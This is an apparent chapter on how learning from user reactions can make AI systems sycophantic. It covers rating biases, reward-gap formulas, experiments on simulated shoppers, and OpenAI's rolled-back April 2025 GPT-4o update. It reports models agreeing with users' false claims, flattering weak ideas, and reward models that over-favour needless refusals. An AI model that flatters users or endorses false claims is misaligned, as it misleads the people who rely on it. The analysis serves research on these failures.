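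The people who rate can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people click to complain about them, so a larger share of ratings comes from personal conversations. A company that compares this year's thumbs ratings with last year's may be comparing ratings from different groups of people.

Many users dislike flattery, but others want it, and an average rating hides the disagreement. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Praise at the top of every answer irritated some people. Some tested the assistant by proposing deliberately weak ideas and watching it approve them. Others, often people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation and said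 it helped. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't say how common each attitude is.

### Follow-up messages

A user's next message can give far more information than a click, and it takes the user no extra effort. But only people who keep talking send one, and most of them don't comment on the last answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample of the neutral messages and found that about 86% were new, unrelated requests.

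Silence therefore indicates neither dislike nor approval, since a disappointed user may also just move on. A company that uses only openly stated opinions will have 17 complaints for every compliment and will mostly learn what annoys people.

Peng and colleagues made up for some of the shortage by counting relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. This is reasonable when the user is curious, but users also ask relevant follow-up questions when an answer leaves something out, such as the price of a dog shampoo, so the rule could reward incomplete answers.

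Users who are refused help with something dangerous often complain, and the complaint counts against the reply even though the refusal was correct. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the 186,000 in their final dataset. They then tested reward models trained with and without the corrections. The smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test pairs without the corrections, compared with 90.4% with them.

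The same corrections made the reward model worse at harmless requests. The share of pairs in which it scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Removing users' unjustified complaints seems to have made it favor refusals too much in general. A few hundred labels determined how strongly it favored refusals for both harmful and harmless requests, so anyone who cleans feedback this way should test both.

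Politeness causes the opposite error by making failures look like successes. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small language model that attempted 30 purchases a day for simulated customers in a simulated online store. A second small model guessed whether each attempt had succeeded from only the customer's request and reaction. Every night the shopping model trained on the attempts labeled successful.

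In one experiment, a shopping model scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed test before any learning. After one night of training, three of the five runs scored between 0 and 3. Each of those three had trained on one to three failures that the customer had been nice about. In one case, the customer wanted size 6.5 loafers for under 60 dollars, and the model bought nothing. The customer replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reaction reader gave this reply its top score, with 92% confidence.

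Using a larger model doesn't automatically solve this. Kongsilp used a model with 32 billion weights to write and label practice reactions, and it labeled about half of its own politely unhappy messages as approval. It worked better to check first whether a message gives a clear verdict on the result. With that change, the small model mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognized also fell, from 70% to 59%.

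### Copied and kept output

Copying a reply, or keeping an edit in a document or program, suggests that the user had a use for the text. This signal comes from users whose tasks produce something they can keep, such as programmers, who accept or delete suggested lines. It can miss the value of advice, because someone who asks whether to leave a job may get an excellent answer and copy none of it.

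Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem in one line:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the reply and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the user would act on liking it on this occasion. The company observes only $Y$, which is 1 if the user copies the reply. This requires both $Y^*$ and $T$ to be 1.

Suppose users like 80% of the assistant's budget tables and 80% of its frank advice, but copy half of the tables they like and only 2% of the advice they like. The copy rates are then 40% and 1.6%. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as bad will be trained to score tables as 25 times as likely to be good, though users like both equally often. A single fixed discount for uncopied replies can't correct this, because users liked two-thirds of the uncopied tables but about 80% of the uncopied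 advice.

Wang and colleagues train two estimators together, one for whether the user likes a reply and one for whether the user would act. For each uncopied reply, they estimate the probability that the user liked it but had no reason to copy it. The researchers prove that training on those probabilities recovers true preferences on average, provided the probabilities are right. Copy logs alone may not be enough to check this, because a 10% copy rate could mean that 20% of users like a reply and half of those copy it, or that 50% like it and a fifth of those copy it. A company could distinguish the two cases by asking a random sample of users what they thought.

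The researchers also didn't test the method on real copying in this work. They started from datasets with known ratings and simulated which replies people would copy. Even a perfect estimate of how much people like a reply wouldn't show whether it's correct, since the groomer could happily copy a budget with a mistake in it.

Rewarding replies that users copy favors text they can paste, whether or not that form suits the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe a group of Claude users who asked for romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and who appeared to use them with little or no change. A copy-based measure would rank those replies among the most successful in the dataset.

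### Reading behavior

A product can also record where the mouse goes and how far the user scrolls. Everyone who reads on a computer leaves some of these traces. These traces measure attention, which is often a sign of interest but can also be a sign of confusion.

Chang and colleagues tested how much reading behavior reveals about preference. They paid 59 online workers to ask chatbots about topics of their choice, and recorded their mouse activity and, through webcams, roughly where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 tasks, workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding reading behavior raised this to 64%. When the researchers used these predictions to train eight language models, the gain in answer quality nearly tripled.

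The 64% may be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including examples they later tested on. The measurements also depend partly on the length and position of the replies. Mouse movement closely tracks eye movement on long replies, because people have to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. People read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one.

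A reward for reading time could therefore favor long or muddled replies. The workers' preferences are also weak evidence of accuracy. Chang and colleagues chose topics that people had heard of but didn't know well, and note that such users rarely find obvious errors in popular models' replies.

### Session length and return visits

These signals appeal to companies because every user supplies them, including those who never rate or copy anything. Session length measures how much people use the assistant in one sitting. A long session can mean the user is absorbed, or that the assistant still hasn't fixed the problem.

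Conversations can get longer while a model succeeds less often. One of Kongsilp's runs trained a model in a simulated customer-service job on conversations that seemed to please the customer. Between the first and fourth weeks, its success rate in practice fell from 17% to under 1%, while its average conversation grew from about 15 turns to 22. The users who had Claude script their romantic messages also came back for the next line 50 or 100 times in one conversation. A reward for session length would have scored both the longer customer-service conversations and these repeated returns as progress.

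Return visits are a better measure in one respect, because the user has had time to find out whether the advice worked. A groomer who loses money for three months after following the advice may not come back. But people also return out of habit or dependence. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4% of the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues analyzed concerned addiction to the assistant's validation.

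Experiments so far have mostly measured what people say they will do. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants who had received endorsement said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They answered right after one exchange, and the study did not record whether they returned. Actual visits months later could show a weaker preference for flattery, or even a preference against it.

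### When users can't check the result

A sincere, clearly worded reaction can still be wrong if the user couldn't see what happened. Kongsilp's customer-service experiment isolates this problem. An AI model played the customer and asked for things such as a flight cancellation, but it never saw the database that determined whether the cancellation went through.

Before any training, the reaction reader classified 34 customers as satisfied, based on the endings of 292 conversations. In 20 of those 34 cases, the task had failed. The classifications were correct, since the customers meant their thanks, but they didn't know about the failures. During training, 80% of the conversations counted as successes were failures, and the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

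Some of that fall had other causes. A comparison model trained only on real successes also got worse, from 23% to 13%, apparently because most of its training examples were airline bookings and it lost skill at other tasks. With three runs of each model, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The 80% figure is firmer, and it is worrying regardless of how training works.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's judgment only where the user could check the result. People can check whether a recipe worked or a program runs, though often only later, and they can say immediately whether an explanation was clear to them. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings given at the end of a chat about a contract, a diagnosis or a business plan mostly measure how convincing the answer sounded.

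### The case for listening to users

Even so, there is good evidence that user feedback contains information a company can't easily get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. A model then revised each answer, either on its own or with feedback of the kind a user might write.

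Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained the fix. A much smaller model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. Even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong helped, by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. With complaints from real conversations, the rate rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

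The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. On the real conversations, it chose the one that solved the problem in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. It tended to favor improvements in style. AI judges seem to miss many of the same errors that AI writers make, which matters because they are the obvious alternative to user feedback.

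The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. An automated grader scored whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A revision that dealt with the complaint could also be wrong, since a user can complain about a correct answer. A filter classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as useful for everyone who asked the same question. The rest were matters of taste, such as a user who wanted a pasta recipe to be vegan.

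Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback before they began and tested revision of single answers, not training. Their evidence supports paying attention to specific written complaints, but not treating a thumbs-up as proof of quality.

Two other results suggest that the benefits extend to training. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on users' follow-up messages, scored 69.7% on a test that compares correct answers with more polished wrong ones. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%, though most of the conventional models did better on an easier, older test. Feedback from ten times as many people also produced a better reward model when the amount of data stayed the same.

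The second result comes from programming, where users can run the code and see if it works. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) labeled each stretch of a coding agent's work as positive, neutral or negative according to user feedback. A model trained toward the positive stretches and away from the negative ones solved 59.8% of a standard set of software problems, compared with 54.2% for a model trained without the labels. On an internal test, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

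Kongsilp's shopping model also learned from its simulated customers, who in that experiment did know whether they had got what they wanted. Once the reaction reader waited for a clear verdict, four of five runs climbed from about 13 to between 53 and 60 in two weeks. Runs trained on the true outcomes reached 63. A model that judged its own work, even when given the customer's words, peaked at 57 on day 4 and fell to 19 by day 14.

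The four good runs then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was so rare that they got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs with true outcomes. The shortage of lessons could explain the decline, although some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Limiting a model with true outcomes to two lessons a day would help settle the question, and Kongsilp lists that experiment as a next step.

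## How a slight reward for agreement becomes a trait

The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study only slightly preferred replies that matched the user's views. But a model trained on such a slight preference can come to agree with false claims several times as often as before.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means training against a reward model that has learned from people's choices. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false claim that the user has stated or implied. Their analysis depends on the *reward gap*, the average reward of responses that show a behavior minus the average reward of those that don't.

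### How training reweights a model's answers

For any prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities toward answers with high rewards. The usual method also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best compromise between the reward and the penalty has a simple form:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

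Here $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $e$ is about 2.718. The number $\beta$ is the optimization pressure, and a larger $\beta$ makes the reward count more relative to the penalty. $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the dog groomer wrongly tells the assistant that the business makes a profit on every visit. Before training, the assistant agrees 20% of the time and corrects the groomer 80% of the time. Corrections earn a reward of 0, and agreeing answers earn a constant reward of $\Delta$. If $\beta\Delta$ is 0.5, agreement gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.33$, while correction keeps its weight of 0.8. After training, the assistant therefore agrees $0.33/1.13$, or about 29%, of the time. If $\beta\Delta$ is 2, the weight of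 agreement is $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$, and the assistant agrees about 65% of the time.

Small rewards can also add up over time. If a company trains each version of its model from the last one, and the gap and the pressure stay the same, every update multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor. Five updates with $\beta\Delta$ at 0.5 would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 29%, 40%, 53%, 65% and then 75%, with no single step larger than 13 points.

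A company can also push replies toward higher reward without changing the model, by generating several and using the one that scores highest. This is called *best-of-N selection*. If agreeing replies always score higher than corrections, best-of-8 selection returns a correction only when all eight replies are corrections. When each reply has an 80% chance of being a correction, the probability of that is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so the groomer gets agreement about 83% of the time.

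A model confident of the right answer is harder to shift. The table repeats the calculation for a model that agrees with the false claim only 1% of the time.

| Agreement before | $\beta\Delta = 0.5$ | $\beta\Delta = 2$ | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

The same extra reward raises the first model's rate by 45 points and the second's by only about 6. But the rare behavior grows more in relative terms, almost sevenfold compared with a little over threefold. A company whose model almost never endorses a dangerous claim should still check for it after training.

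### Which behaviors grow

The same formula shows which behaviors become more common. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E$ stand for the average over the answers that the model gave before training. The old rate of agreement is $E[g]$. The new rate is $E[g\,e^{\beta r}]$ divided by $E[e^{\beta r}]$, which is another way of writing $Z$. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

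$$\text{change} = \frac{E[g\,e^{\beta r}] - E[g]\,E[e^{\beta r}]}{E[e^{\beta r}]}$$

The numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The denominator is always positive, so agreement grows exactly when it tends to occur with high reward among the answers the model already produces. For the groomer, with $\beta\Delta$ at 0.5, the numerator is $0.330 - 0.2 \times 1.130 \approx 0.104$. Dividing by 1.130 gives 0.092, the rise of about nine percentage points from 20% to 29%.

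This derivation isn't specific to agreement. If $g$ marks replies that contain "bye", the formula describes how Meta's assistant came to say goodbye too often. The formula also applies when a trait barely changes in frequency. When Sharma, McCain and colleagues selected replies with an Anthropic reward model, disempowering replies hardly became more common, so they must have been about as common among the top-scoring replies as among the rest.

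When the pressure is light, the change is approximately

$$\text{change} \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the old rate of agreement. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when a model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always or nearly never agrees, which is why confidence protects it.

Under heavy pressure, the average gap can mislead, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives enormous weight to the few highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement becomes less common despite earning more on average. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1 point, nine in ten corrections earn 0, and one in ten is so good that it earns 3. If 20% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to 23% when $\beta$ is 0.5 but falls to 4% when $\beta$ is 2, because the excellent corrections then receive most of the weight. An auditor with access to the reward model should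 therefore check the top scores as well as the averages.

### How people's choices become a reward gap

A reward model learns from comparisons by finding scores that explain which replies people chose. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

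Solving for the difference gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If people choose an agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time, the agreeing reply scores about 0.2 higher. This gap is small, but with a $\beta$ of 10, $\beta\Delta$ is 2, which is enough to raise the groomer's assistant from 20% agreement to 65%. Shapira and colleagues examined values of $\beta$ from 1 to 100 in their measurements.

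A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the groomer. Nine are mildly encouraging, and people prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth urges the groomer to borrow against the house, and people prefer it to a correction only 1% of the time. Overall, people choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But each of the nine scores about 0.41 higher than a correction and the tenth scores about 4.60 lower, so agreement scores on average about 0.09 lower than a correction.

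Very light training on these scores would make agreement slightly rarer, but heavier training would make it more common, because the tenth reply would almost disappear while the other nine would still score higher than a correction. With a $\beta$ of 2, agreement would rise from 20% to about 34%.

Real preferences can also be inconsistent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all their choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that a lean toward agreement still produces a positive gap if the lean is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. Otherwise, the gap can be negative.

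Real preference data favors validating replies only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how strongly replies validated the user's claims in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

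The lean toward agreement was often largest when the user was right. That weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, but it doesn't make the data safe to train on. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could learn from these correct claims to score agreement highly in general, including agreement with false claims.

### Do people reward agreement more in their own conversations?

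According to Shapira and colleagues, people might prefer a reply that agrees with a false claim because it is kinder to the user or because they believe the claim themselves. Someone who makes the claim in a prompt in earnest usually does believe it. The researchers therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward sycophancy more than independent raters do. They call this effect *author coupling* but have not tested for it.

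If they are right, this matters a great deal for products that learn from their users, because the person who clicks thumbs-up is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. A stranger reading the groomer's conversation might subtract costs from revenue to check whether the business is profitable, but the groomer already believes it is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures are weak evidence for this. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the lean toward validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's collection, where crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Across all claims, however, Anthropic's collection leaned slightly more toward validation than Chatbot Arena did. The collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain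 the pattern.

People seem to mark down an assistant that disagrees with them. Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that participants rated a deliberately accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than more agreeable versions of the same model. But a proper test of this would have both the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger judge the same pair of replies.

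### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from existing tests and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, then guesses that it can. In other cases, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

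For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, then scored the replies.

Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one. The share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger one didn't solve the problem.

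Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, but training may still increase sycophancy overall, because a rate of 20% can fall by only 20 points but can rise by 80. In an extreme case, agreement would always score higher on 35% of prompts and correction would always score higher on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight replies would then raise agreement to 83% on the first group and cut it almost to zero on the second. The overall rate would rise from 20% to about 29%.

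The instruction to support the user probably made replies warmer as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so some of the gap behind the 30 to 40% figure may be a reward for an encouraging style. The figure also counts a tiny gap the same as a large one. Because it comes from test questions with planted mistakes, it doesn't measure how often the problem arises among a company's own users.

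The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, had a different model write several replies to each, and kept the reply the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the kept replies agreed with the mistake more often on positive-gap prompts and less often on negative-gap prompts.

This result partly follows from the setup, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the replies. But the gap, measured on replies written on request, also predicted the outcome for another model's ordinary replies. A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

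The theory is also idealized, because it assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and training that reaches the exact best compromise for each prompt separately. In practice, training doesn't fully reach that compromise, what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others, and the model sometimes exploits the reward model's errors. Figures such as 65% are therefore illustrations, and the same caution applies to the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive as a remedy. The formula for best-of-N selection is exact, because selection involves no training.

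### Where the starting rate comes from

The formula takes the model's original rate of agreement as given, and researchers disagree about where that rate comes from. Many have attributed it to training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that some forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, although a model's tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. More recent work uses open models whose developers publish a copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training.

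*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three such models at every stage. One test counts how often a model responds to requests for personal advice and similar messages by validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% |
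| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. Across this and two other tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's score for agreeing with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a later stage, which rewards checkable answers.

Part of the disagreement comes from calling different behaviors by the same name. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even base models shifted toward B. They shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong.

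When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but every checkpoint after fine-tuning gave them up more often. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2 more often. So a model can learn from ordinary text to weigh what people tell it, and learn later to back down from its own answers.

Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models much more confident in their answers but usually not much more accurate. A more confident model changes its answer less often under the same influence, like the model in the table that started at 1%. A low rate of giving in can therefore reflect stubbornness, and a stubborn model is also more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user is right.

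The best evidence that preference training makes a model more likely to give in to objections comes from OLMo 3, though it doesn't fit the simple explanation of biased choices either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward.

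Yet the preference data did not favor agreement. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be which model wrote the replies. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training toward the large model's replies and away from the small model's apparently passed on that difference, even though the replies themselves didn't show it. A model trained on only those pairs gave in 35% of the time. With the preferred and rejected replies swapped, the rate was 0.6%.

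Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar failure to find the source in the same data. The reweighting formula may still hold, because this kind of training creates an implied reward from the difference between the two writers. But an auditor who read the comparisons looking for a preference for agreement would have found nothing wrong.

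Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 model on math and medical questions, with objections that escalated to arguments and citations. During preference training, the rate at which it gave in rose much less, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The model was already giving in most of the time, which may have left less room for an increase. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training made the model give in slightly less often.

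These findings make it unlikely that feedback creates sycophancy from nothing, but they are weak evidence about feedback from users. AI models wrote or judged most of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so little of it came from users. Human preferences also influenced the fine-tuning examples, because stronger models wrote many of them and, as Yang and colleagues note, those models had already been through preference training.

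Earlier training and user feedback can also both be responsible. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the 20% comes from earlier training and the reward gap comes from feedback. Agreement grows only when both are present. A small gap is a greater risk for a company that starts with a flattering model than for one whose model rarely flatters.

Comparing averages before and after the feedback stage may not show what that stage did. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models on moral dilemmas in which the user disputes the assistant's verdict. Most models already gave in before post-training, and post-training typically raised or lowered the average by about 11 points.

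Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on most. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference stage to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. An auditor who tests the version from before feedback training should therefore compare it with the later version question by question, because the average can stay the same even if the model starts giving in on questions where it previously didn't.

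## What went wrong in products trained on user reactions

More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, Cursor, Meta and the chatbot company Chai, which have all published accounts of how they used their users' reactions in live products. The first three found that their models had picked up unwanted behavior. Chai reported large gains but no measure of harm.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and complaints about its flattery started right away. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also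 fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI normally tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one update. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

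Changes that pass separate tests can cause problems when combined. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.25 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.1 points in favor of flattery. The frank reply still leads by 0.15 points with any one change and by 0.05 with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, so training makes flattery more common.

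The combined model then went through several reviews before release. Results from the offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. But none of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behavior discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

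Some staff who tried the model by hand had doubts, but accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal test results.

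OpenAI released the model because users approved of it, even though testers had doubts. A week later, the company said that decision was wrong.

### Why the A/B test favored the faulty version

An A/B test scored by user approval can show whether training raised approval, but not whether the increase came from more useful answers or from flattery.

Suppose that 6% of replies praising a weak business plan get a thumbs-up, compared with 4% of replies criticizing one. The old version of an assistant praises weak plans 20% of the time, and the new version does so 65% of the time. Their thumbs-up rates are

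$$\text{old} = 0.20 \times 6\% + 0.80 \times 4\% = 4.4\%$$

$$\text{new} = 0.65 \times 6\% + 0.35 \times 4\% = 5.3\%$$

The new version gets a fifth more approval, so it wins the test, even though it endorses more than three times as many weak plans. Testing more people would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice, because users' preference for praise biases every sample in the same direction.

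Other common measures don't necessarily provide an independent check. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may also choose the more flattering of two replies and return the next day. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received endorsing replies said they were more likely to return with similar questions. If daily visits and ratings both rise, both may reflect the same preference for flattery.

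The public complaints are consistent with the A/B result, because average approval can rise while a minority of users becomes very annoyed. Each of those users counts only once in the test, but after a release they can also compare examples in public. Some, like the person with the cereal cafe, test the assistant with an obviously bad idea, which makes the problem much easier to recognize because they already know the right answer.

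### How much is known about the cause

OpenAI's description of its own decisions is reliable enough. The company added the thumbs signal, had no launch test for sycophancy, and released the model despite its testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much it contributed.

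Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports OpenAI's suspicion, but the article doesn't explain how the teams reached that conclusion or how much of the flattery this weighting accounted for.

The new signal can't explain all of the sycophancy, because the late March version that OpenAI went back to was already too flattering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version. OpenAI kept it anyway because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding.

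Ratings might have contributed to the earlier flattery too. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it teaches models to follow its principles. In its second, it describes an additional reward signal introduced with the April update. OpenAI explains in neither account how the earlier use of ratings differed from the new one.

### What OpenAI changed and measured afterward

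In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It later promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and, in some cases, invite volunteers to try new versions early.

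When training GPT-5, OpenAI graded replies for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users.

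So a live A/B test can detect sycophancy if the company grades the replies instead of relying on users' approval. But the results were preliminary, and OpenAI reported only the relative drop in sycophancy, so readers can't tell how common it remained. OpenAI also designed both the training and the measurements. If it used similar grading for both, the measured improvement may be larger than a person reading the replies would have noticed.

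*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, supports the claim of progress. It reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in test conversations and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn.

The audit also compared the versions of ChatGPT-5 that developers could access in August and October 2025. Harmful behaviors outnumbered beneficial ones by about ten to one in the August version, but beneficial behaviors led by about the same ratio in October. Anyone relying on a published sycophancy score therefore needs to know which version it describes.

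OpenAI's later published tests focus more on people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made after work with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users about mental health and emotional reliance, in which graders check every reply. These tests don't measure whether the assistant will give users unwelcome news, such as telling a dog groomer that the business loses money on every visit. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a heading for mental health tests but none for sycophancy, although a sycophancy test could appear under another heading.

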